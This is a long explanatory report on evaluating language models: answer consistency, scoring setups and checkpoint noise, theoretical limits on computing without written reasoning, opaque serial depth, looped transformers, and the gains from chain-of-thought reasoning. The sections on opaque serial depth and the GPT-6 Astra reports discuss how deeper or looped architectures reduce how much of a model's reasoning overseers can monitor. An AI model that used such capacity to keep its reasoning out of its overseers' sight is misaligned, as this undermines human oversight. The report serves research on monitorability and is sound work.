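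A model can give the same answer to every version of a question and still be inaccurate. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the more consistent ones were less accurate (−0.51). Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six tests, between 22% and 27%. This would happen if each of them always chose the same option number, however the question was phrased. Their consistency would then reflect the same trouble with answer labels that GPT-3 had.

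When Lunardi and colleagues let the models reason in writing and took a majority vote over five attempts, consistency fell by about 7%. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, even in the models that could reason usefully. These were mostly models from 2023 and 2024 that had not been trained to reason at length.

Newer models are far more accurate on simple questions but still not fully consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. The models could reason before answering, so this is not a test of direct answers.

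| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in a family | 100% |
| Consistently correct across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the model at 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

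Random failures alone would produce some of this gap. A model that is right 97% of the time, with failures falling at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Failures are also more common on Kelly and colleagues' questions than they would be on easy questions in general, because an original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a text-only test doesn't measure. The size of the gap therefore can't be assumed to hold for direct-answer tests. But in those tests too, a single-try average of 97% may describe a model that always fails on 3% of the questions, or one that sometimes fails on many more.

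Telling these apart takes repeated attempts and variants, and for very reliable models it takes a great many. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, compares a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. On 1,000 questions, the first would make one mistake on average and the second would probably make none, but the first would also make none about a third of the time. On grade-school maths problems with changeable numbers, Kim and colleagues found that the failures of several small post-trained models were systematic, not random. By concentrating on the cases where failure was likely, they could estimate the failure rate with up to 156 times fewer runs. When failures are systematic, repeating one version of a question may never reveal a weakness that different numbers would reveal immediately.

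### Changing the scoring setup

Paraphrasing barely changed the order of the models, but changing the scoring setup can nearly reverse it. Qian and colleagues show this with a decision that developers of base models regularly face, which is choosing the collection of text to train a large model on. The developer trains a small model on each candidate collection and picks the collection whose model scores best.

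Qian and colleagues trained or obtained 26 base models with the same architecture and 2 billion parameters each. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models otherwise differed only in the source of their training text. Some learned from one of four collections of web pages, and others from text machine-translated from English. Qian and colleagues tested 11 checkpoints of each model, using a set of 80 tasks across the four languages.

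The six Norwegian models were ranked under two complete setups. Both used five worked examples and kept the best result over several prompts. One setup measured accuracy with the cloze formulation and raw scores. The other used answer letters and measured the probability of the correct one. The setups also rescaled and averaged the scores differently. At the end of training, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.6, meaning that they put 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite order. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, came first under the cloze setup and last under the letter setup, while two models trained on translated text moved from the bottom to the top. A developer could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about translated text, depending on the setup.

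To find out which setups deserve more trust, Qian and colleagues varied eight choices:

- the number of worked examples (none or five)
- the number of prompt wordings, and whether to average the results or keep the best
- the method of rescaling scores
- the method of averaging across tasks
- the formulation (cloze, letters or hybrid)
- the correction for length or prior probability
- the measure (accuracy or one of the two continuous measures)
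- greedy decoding or random sampling, for tasks with written answers

They judged every combination by three meta-measures, so called because they measure a test rather than a model. Monotonicity is how consistently scores rise as training continues, calculated as the rank correlation between a checkpoint's score and the amount of text the model has trained on. Non-randomness is the gap between the best model's final score and chance, divided by how much scores fluctuate over the last five checkpoints. Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's tau between model rankings at consecutive checkpoints.

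They then compared pairs of setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better, averaging over the three properties. They repeated this on three larger base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Option | Comparisons won, 2B models | Comparisons won, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze formulation | 76% | 61% |
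| Multiple-choice formulation (letters) | 20% | 38% |
| Single prompt | 37% | 35% |

Accuracy does so badly on small models because, on many questions, they don't yet rank the correct option first, as larger models more often do. Judged on monotonicity alone, accuracy won 9% of comparisons for small models and 53% for larger ones. At both sizes, five worked examples did better than none, and several prompts did better than one. Qian and colleagues regard the differences between the sizes as only suggestive, since three large models allow few comparisons of rankings.

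The two setups that produced the reversed rankings each used one of the worst options for small models, accuracy in the cloze setup and letters in the other. The reversal shows that settings testers do use can produce conflicting rankings, but not that two well-chosen setups would disagree as badly. Choosing well seems manageable. When Qian and colleagues combined the best option for each choice, the resulting setup ranked sixth out of 264, with an overall score of 0.93 against 0.95 for the best.

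A setup can look good on these properties for the wrong reasons. For example, keeping the best result over several prompts raises non-randomness partly because the highest of several noisy scores is higher than their average. Keeping the best result added 3 points of accuracy on average after only 2 billion tokens of training, when the models had learned little.

Qian and colleagues warn that the setups they recommend as most informative are not necessarily the most valid, because a setup can do well on all three properties while measuring only a narrow ability. This might matter for answer probability, which could rise steadily because the model is getting better at predicting text of that kind, even if the wrong options gain just as much. The scores would then climb smoothly and separate the models well without showing that any model had become better at telling right answers from wrong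 ones. PMI has the opposite problem. It gave Holtzman and colleagues their highest accuracies on many datasets, but in the 2B models it won only 18% of its comparisons on monotonicity.

### Fluctuation between checkpoints

Qian and colleagues used score fluctuations during training to judge a setup. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied these fluctuations, also in base models. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points. A developer comparing two models at their final checkpoints could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the training data.

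To measure how much this matters, they used DataDecide, a collection of base models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained on 25 different collections of text, at sizes from 60 million to about a billion parameters. If the small model trained on text A beats the small model trained on text B, does the same hold for the large models? Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the answer is yes:

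decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes ÷ all pairs

The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and tossing a coin for each pair would give a decision accuracy of 50% on average. Decision accuracy is Kendall's tau rescaled to run from 0% to 100%, so the two Norwegian rankings with a tau of −0.6 agree on 20% of pairs.

Heineman and colleagues wanted to predict which benchmarks would have high decision accuracy without training large models to find out. They proposed two quantities:

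signal = (highest model's score − lowest model's score) ÷ average score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints ÷ their average

Suppose the models' scores range from 30% to 42%, with an average of 36%, and a typical model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.6 points around that average. The signal is the range divided by the average, 12 ÷ 36, or 0.33. The noise is the standard deviation divided by the average, 0.6 ÷ 36, or 0.017. The signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

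Measuring noise across a model's last few checkpoints requires no extra training. To check whether this was a reasonable substitute for retraining a model from scratch, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more one-billion-parameter models, half with different random starting weights and half with the training text in a different order. Benchmarks on which these models' scores varied more also tended to have more noise between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for text order).

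The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. The ratio matters because a small amount of noise can reorder models whose scores are close together but does little harm when the scores are far apart. A correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation between benchmarks unexplained, so a high ratio does not guarantee high decision accuracy on any particular benchmark.

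The signal-to-noise ratio also helps explain why a larger test isn't always better. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by this ratio and found that the best 16 gave a higher ratio than the full exam and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On AutoBencher, a test generated by a language model, the best six subjects raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Miller's standard error shrinks as questions are added, but it does not include changes in the model during training. BoolQ, for example, has little error from its sample of questions but a lot of noise between checkpoints.

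Heineman and colleagues suggest that subjects with low ratios may contain faulty questions. Earlier reviewers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is only modest support, because 20 of the 57 subjects picked at random would include about seven of them.

Averaging a model's scores over its last few checkpoints took little compute but made less difference. Doing this for both the small and large models raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Most individual benchmarks moved by less than a point. HellaSwag improved from 92.4% to 94.0%, while MMLU stayed at about 91.5% and SocialIQA, a test of everyday social situations, fell from 79.9% to 79.0%. Averaging helped more reliably for predicting a model's final ranking partway through its training.

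The largest gains came from replacing accuracy and similar measures with bits per byte, the negative base-2 log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. It is close to the per-character score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Like answer probability, it ignores the wrong options. The table shows how well models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking of models with a billion.

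| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual measure | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual measure | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |

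Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, most of all on tests that small models can hardly do, such as Minerva MATH, a set of competition problems. The small models solved so few of these problems that counting their correct solutions predicted the order of the larger models about as well as a coin toss. Bits per byte still measures how much probability a model assigns to the correct solution.

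Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy by comparing small and large models on the same measure. The 90% for Minerva MATH means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. This is separate from whether it also predicts which of the larger models will solve the most problems, which is harder to answer once post-training has changed the models.

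## What theory says a model can compute without writing

Better scoring makes the results of a direct-answer test more consistent, but it can't increase how much the model can compute before answering. The model must produce its answer in one forward pass, or a few if the answer is several tokens long, and each pass has a limited number of sequential steps. Complexity theorists have worked out many of the consequences of this limit, and in 2026 researchers began to count the steps.

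### A fixed number of rounds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. In each layer, a part called attention gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward network then processes each position separately. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it has 96 rounds of calculation to get from the question to the next token.

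Within a round, the network does a vast number of calculations at the same time, so some tasks need few rounds. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but they fit into three rounds. The first round adds the numbers in four pairs, the second adds those four totals in two pairs, and the third adds the last two totals. Adding a thousand numbers takes only ten rounds.

Other tasks don't divide up like this. One example is to start with 5, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 23, and repeat with each result, which gives 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 12 and so on. Each squaring needs the result of the one before it, so extra helpers wouldn't speed it up. A model might remember the answers for numbers this small, but cryptographers believe there is no shortcut for large numbers of a suitable kind.

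A model can get around this limit by writing. As in the cafeteria problem, each written result joins the input to the next forward pass, which starts again at the bottom layer with all 96 rounds available. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. This works only if the written token carries a result, which is how they explain why a row of dots did not help in an early experiment.

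### What theorists have proved

The formal results compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits of constant depth can reproduce anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one pass. As the input grows, the number of gates may grow up to a polynomial limit, but the depth stays the same. The circuits use threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve.

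The proof's main assumption is that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of tokens. Earlier work assumed infinite precision and concluded that transformers could compute anything a computer can.

Proving that transformers can't do a specific task usually requires a conjecture in addition to this bound. Most theorists believe, but nobody has proved, that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time need more than a logarithmic amount of memory. If so, no transformer of this kind can solve systems of linear equations of every size in one pass. Under similar conjectures, Merrill and Sabharwal list planning and several logic problems as other problems that such transformers can't solve. They also speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and parallelism makes it practical to train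 such large models.

Theorists still use the bound, and some questions about it remain open. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) applies it to the problem of working out what a student has mastered when each concept depends on earlier ones. It is still unknown whether TC⁰ circuits can solve this problem in general.

Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for networks whose precision stays constant, as it does in real ones. Without writing, these networks can't determine whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. If the network can write T tokens first, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can.

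In the proof, the model imitates a circuit by writing out the value of one gate at a time. The encoding of each position in the text stores what the next gate does and which two earlier values it needs. Attention looks up those values, the feedforward network combines them, and the model writes the result so that later steps can use it. The model can therefore imitate a very deep circuit without more layers, provided it can write enough tokens.

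*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had reached similar conclusions for more familiar mathematics. It proved that transformers can solve some problems by writing intermediate steps that they cannot solve by answering directly. The tasks it studied included evaluating arithmetic expressions, solving linear equations and dynamic programming (solving a large problem by first solving a series of smaller ones).

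*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a written chain adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input's length. As an intuitive explanation, Li and colleagues note that ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 possible chains, and a wide enough network could check all of them at once. So an answer of three or four tokens probably still shows what the model can compute without written reasoning, especially since those tokens have to spell out the answer and can't record intermediate steps.

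### An experiment with small transformers

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. One was adding numbers and keeping the remainder, which parallel circuits can do. The others were repeated squaring, evaluating a circuit, and finding the combined result of a series of rearrangements of five objects, like tracking five cups as someone shuffles them.

One group of models learned only the final answer, and a second learned to write each intermediate result before the answer. A third group had the intermediate results as extra training targets but could not feed them back into the input. The third group was a control, because training on written steps also gives a model more information about the task, and that alone might have explained the second group's success.

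On the five-object task, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing, while models that wrote their steps did well. On repeated squaring, one layer was enough when the model could write its steps. Extra training information did not close the gap on the three serial tasks. On the addition task, shallow models in the control group did well at moderate lengths. These results roughly match the theory's predictions, but they come from small networks, each trained on a single task, which are very different from pretrained language models.

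### Why the theorems don't set a benchmark score

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their negative results are asymptotic, meaning they apply once the input is large enough, and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on small inputs. The theorems don't give that threshold for any particular model.

In the shuffled-cups problem, two shuffles in a row amount to one combined shuffle, so a network can combine them in pairs, just as it adds numbers in pairs. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds, and if each layer could do one round, 96 layers would be enough for 2⁹⁶ shuffles. The theorem still holds, because a long enough sequence will exceed any fixed number of layers, but no test will contain a question with 2⁹⁶ shuffles. Li and colleagues' models failed on far shorter sequences, perhaps because they had few layers or because they did not learn the pairing method in training.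 Conversely, constant-precision transformers can't check long strings for an even number of 1s, yet Li and colleagues report that one layer was enough in practice.

The theorems also describe what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. However, a benchmark is a finite list of questions, and a large enough network could in principle store all the answers. The theory is therefore compatible with any score on any benchmark, but it does give a reason to expect direct answers to get worse as questions require longer chains of dependent steps.

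Because the limits hold for any weights, they apply to both a base model and a post-trained model with its reasoning switched off. Post-training doesn't add layers, but it may teach a model to use its existing layers better. Developers have experimented with training models to do in one forward pass what had taken several written steps. A model's score with reasoning off can therefore rise even if the number of rounds stays the same.

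### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers only roughly measures how much a model can do in sequence, since designers can divide the same calculation into layers in different ways. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a more exact measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. They study it for safety, because developers monitor models partly by reading their chains of thought. The same quantity also limits how many dependent steps a model can take in a direct-answer test.

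To calculate it, they break the network down into operations on at most two numbers and find the longest path. They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
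- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them in pairs, which takes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3, or 9. Strictly, depth is defined by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The bound therefore grows much more slowly than model size, increasing only 2.6-fold for a 27-fold increase in parameters.

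Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the rule for what counts as readable. Broadly, they count tokens whose meanings come from pretraining on human text. They find that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in models with public weights. The same team, at the safety group Redwood Research, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

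depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ of the hidden dimension + log₂ of the text length + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For GPT-3, with a hidden dimension of 12,288 and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens, the depth is about 96 × (56 + 11 + 17), or 8,064. Redwood Research found no open-source model with written reasoning above 17,000. If that is right, the deepest open models have only about twice the depth of a model from 2020, and most of the extra sequential computation since then has come from writing more. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues count steps a little differently, so the Gemma figures aren't directly comparable.)

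Redwood Research regards the measure's high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a flaw in the definition, because the figure comes from long sequences of operations that do very little computation. Depth is also only an upper limit, and a model may use a small part of it on any given question.

### Networks that loop

A developer can increase depth without adding weights by running the same layers more than once. Researchers call such a network a looped transformer or a recurrent-depth model. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with public weights. It passes the text through 22 layers, then feeds the result through the same 22 again before producing a token, which gives it 44 rounds with the weights of only 22 layers. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 rounds.

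Raschka describes an experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters in which the user chooses the number of loops. The model has two opening layers, four that repeat and two closing ones, so 8 loops give 36 rounds and 64 loops give 260. Its scores on HellaSwag, the test of choosing the best continuation of a passage, largely stopped improving after about 8 loops, but its scores on grade-school maths and programming kept improving. The model can also write out its reasoning, so some of the later gains may come from better written steps. Another experiment suggests a similar split, since looping hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved its results on multi-step maths problems.

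Other designs can do longer calculations without readable text. In latent reasoning, a model feeds the whole list of numbers from its top layer back into the bottom one instead of writing a token. The table, based on analyses by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and by Redwood Research, compares the longest such calculation for each design.

| Design | Longest calculation without readable text |
|---|---|
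| Standard transformer | One forward pass |
| All layers looped *k* times | *k* times as long |
| Latent reasoning for *m* steps | *m* times as long |
| Network that carries a hidden state from each token to the next | Grows with the length of the text |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No limit from the network's size |

In the fourth design, lengthening the prompt with worked examples could give the model more sequential steps. But some networks of this type, such as Mamba, can be computed with a much shallower equivalent calculation, so their real depth is only moderately greater than a standard transformer's.

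### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the model's better performance also meant it would reveal less of its "thinking". An anonymous source told The Information that the technique was recurrent depth, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

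*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy its method and take it further. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood Research's depth measure, wrote after the release that Astra appeared to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head" (Semafor, *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026).

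OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses looping, and when Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred back to Pachocki's post. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible.

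Pachocki's figure is hard to use because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. Raschka thinks Astra very likely loops, but points out that ordinary extra layers could also produce a factor of two. If the figure is right, it rules out the more extreme designs in the table, at least at large scale. A doubling is still large by past standards, and Redwood Research considers it equivalent to years of growth in ordinary models.

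OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't name architecture as a cause. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the change to the model's greater intelligence and not to its architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Raschka also doubts that looping explains it. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with extra depth being a significant part of it. Outsiders can't determine the cause without details of the architecture.

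### Comparing models that write nothing

An instruction to answer without reasoning controls what a model writes, but not how many times it runs its layers before writing. A model with 44 rounds and one with 192 can both follow the instruction, yet have very different amounts of sequential computation available. Some looped designs also decide how many loops to run for each token, so a harder question may get more computation, which doesn't happen in a standard transformer.

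This complicates comparisons between generations of models. If a new model beats an older one with reasoning switched off, the score alone can't show whether the new model has more depth, uses the same depth better, or remembers more. When the weights are public, a tester can count the layers and loops and report them next to the score. Only the developer can do this for a closed model, and Sheffield and colleagues argue that developers should track and publish the depth of their models, which they can calculate before training begins.

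## What written reasoning adds: the same model tested both ways

Theory suggests that writing should help most with long chains of dependent steps, but it can't be used to predict how many points a particular model will gain on a particular test. To measure the gain, researchers give a model the same questions twice and vary whether, or how much, it may write before answering. The difference between the two scores only estimates the gain from writing, because the prompt usually changes too and may also affect the score.

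### The early pattern: gains in mathematics and logic

In published results, a chain of thought helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, though by 2024 many researchers expected it to help with almost any question that takes some thinking. For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, making 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

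They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and saw the same pattern. Written reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but hardly changed them on tests of common sense, reading and language understanding. One common-sense question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and intermediate steps seem unlikely to help answer it. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

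Solving a maths problem involves deciding what to calculate and then calculating it. To separate the two, Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan for each problem as a short Python program. The answer then came from the model responding at once, from the model working through the program in writing, or from a Python interpreter running it. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for only a minor part of the gain from written reasoning. Models did better when they tracked the calculation in writing, and results were usually better still when the interpreter ran the program. Writing seems to have helped mainly by keeping intermediate results available, as in the cafeteria problem.

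These models wrote only a short chain of reasoning, and only because the prompt asked for one. Results from models trained to reason at length are less consistent.

### Reasoning budgets on Qwen3 and gpt-oss

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured how accuracy grows with the amount of reasoning. They had Qwen3-14B, a model with public weights, reason about 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and read the probabilities of the answer letters. If the model had finished before the cutoff, they used its own answer. Setting the limit to zero tokens makes this a test with reasoning off.

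| Limit on reasoning (tokens) | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |

More than three-quarters of the gain came within the first 2,048 tokens. Without a limit, the model typically finished an MMLU-Pro question in about 1,000 tokens, so the higher limits affected only the questions it reasoned about longest.

Carlon and colleagues tested whether the model's written reasoning helped because of its content or only because it added text. When they replaced it with equally long reasoning about a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points. Shuffled or random tokens did less damage, but the model still did better with its own reasoning.

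OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Answers from completed low- or medium-effort reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort reasoning stopped at the same length. At 512 tokens, most of this advantage arose because the lower settings had finished reasoning and the high setting had not. High-effort reasoning could reach a higher final accuracy when allowed to finish. The gain from written reasoning for a given model therefore depends on the token limit and the effort setting, and a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing both.

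### Gemma 4 and other models with a reasoning switch

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer et al., 2026) reports scores for two small post-trained models from Google's Gemma 4 family, with reasoning off and on.

| Test | E2B, off | E2B, on | E4B, off | E4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5% | 69.9% | 54.3% | 76.0% |
| GPQA | 28.8% | 27.8% | 30.3% | 43.9% |
| HellaSwag | 48.7% | 63.1% | 53.7% | 80.9% |

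These figures don't fit the 2024 pattern. HellaSwag contains no mathematics, yet the larger model gained 27 points on it. The 32-point gain on MMLU is also probably too large to come from its mathematical questions alone. One possible explanation is that these models are bad at answering immediately, even when they have learned the answer, because post-training trained them more to reason first. On GPQA, the smaller model stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, both with and without written reasoning, perhaps because it lacked the scientific knowledge to reason from.

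Other comparisons show gains of very different sizes. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models sorted astronomical observations into five classes, reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B by 7 to 12 points. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted how individual people had answered a survey, reasoning changed accuracy by two points at most, although Qwen 3 took 21 times as long per prediction. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B on sources containing impossible statistics. None of the four distinguished these from valid statistics any better with reasoning on.

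Reasoning can also lower a score. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters in a text. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored about 90% with reasoning off and lower with it on. Gemma4-31B scored nearly the same either way on four tasks it had almost mastered. When a model's score is already close to perfect, reasoning has little room to help but can still introduce mistakes.

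Turning reasoning mode off does not guarantee a direct answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's visible replies to competition maths problems still contained reflective phrases typical of reasoning when the mode was off. The replies were also much longer than those of an older model with no reasoning mode, and even that model wrote out a solution. If a tester allows such replies, both conditions include written reasoning, and the difference between them understates what writing adds. Reading the answer letters directly, as Carlon and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

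### Microsoft's comparison across task types

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested nine models on a broader set of tasks, covering eight kinds of problem. They compared conventional models with reasoning models, so the models being compared had different weights. The table shows two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

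| Task | GPT-4o | o1 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical constraints (3SAT) | 13.0% | 88.9% | 75.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 7.3% | 73.3% | 66.0 |
| Finding a meeting time | 27.9% | 86.1% | 58.2 |
| Olympiad maths (Omni-MATH) | 26.9% | 67.5% | 40.6 |
| Shortest route through a set of points | 10.2% | 45.8% | 35.6 |
| Questions about a maze | 45.1% | 80.0% | 34.9 |
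| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 48.1% | 76.7% | 28.6 |
| Relative positions on a map | 66.4% | 83.8% | 17.4 |

The largest differences are on problems where a solver can try something, check it and go back. These include planning a meeting, which isn't usually considered mathematics. However, GPT-4o could also write out its steps in these tests, so the table shows the effect of training a model to reason at length, together with any other differences between the two models. GPT-4o might well score lower if it had to answer directly.

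### Why writing helps a model remember

Written reasoning can also help a model recall a single fact, though it is less obvious why, since there are no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 2,000 short factual questions, with reasoning on and off. All three answered more questions correctly with reasoning on. The gap persisted, and often widened, when the models had up to 100 attempts at each question, so extra attempts did not make up for the missing reasoning. Reasoning showed no sign of helping more on questions labelled complex than on simple ones, though there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

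Further experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash pointed to two causes. The first is that the model recalls related facts that lead it to the answer. Gekhman and colleagues took a short list of facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the list in the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

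The second cause is extra computation. When the model's reasoning was replaced with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions and 55.4% on the other, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% with reasoning off. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the text mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode. On the first set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

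### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Meaningless text can help a model even when the model doesn't write it. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, using 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. The prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number. Greenblatt started the replies of Anthropic's models with "Answer:", so they had to give the answer immediately.

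| Condition, Claude Opus 4.5 | Correct |
|---|---|
| Problem stated once | 45.2% |
| Problem, then the numbers from 1 to 300 | 51.0% |
| Problem stated five times | 51.2% |
| Written reasoning of up to 12,000 tokens | 90.6% |

Dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers. The prompt explained that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, and a reader suggested that this explanation might have helped by signalling that a correct answer mattered. Greenblatt therefore tested the explanation without the filler, and the score was 45.8%, almost the same as the no-filler baseline. With the filler but no explanation, the score was 50.4%, so the filler itself made the difference.

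The 300 extra numbers give the model at least 300 more positions in which to work on the problem, and later positions can use the results. This allows more parallel calculation but adds no layers. Repeating the problem may also help in another way. The model processes each word using only the text up to that point, and for every word in the second copy, that text includes the whole problem.

The size of the effect varies between models. Neither method measurably improved GPT-4's or GPT-4o's scores. On a separate set of generated arithmetic problems, Claude Opus 4 scored 44.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.2% when the problem appeared once, compared with 54.7% and 60.3% when it appeared ten times. Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8%, although it had raised that model's score on the competition problems.

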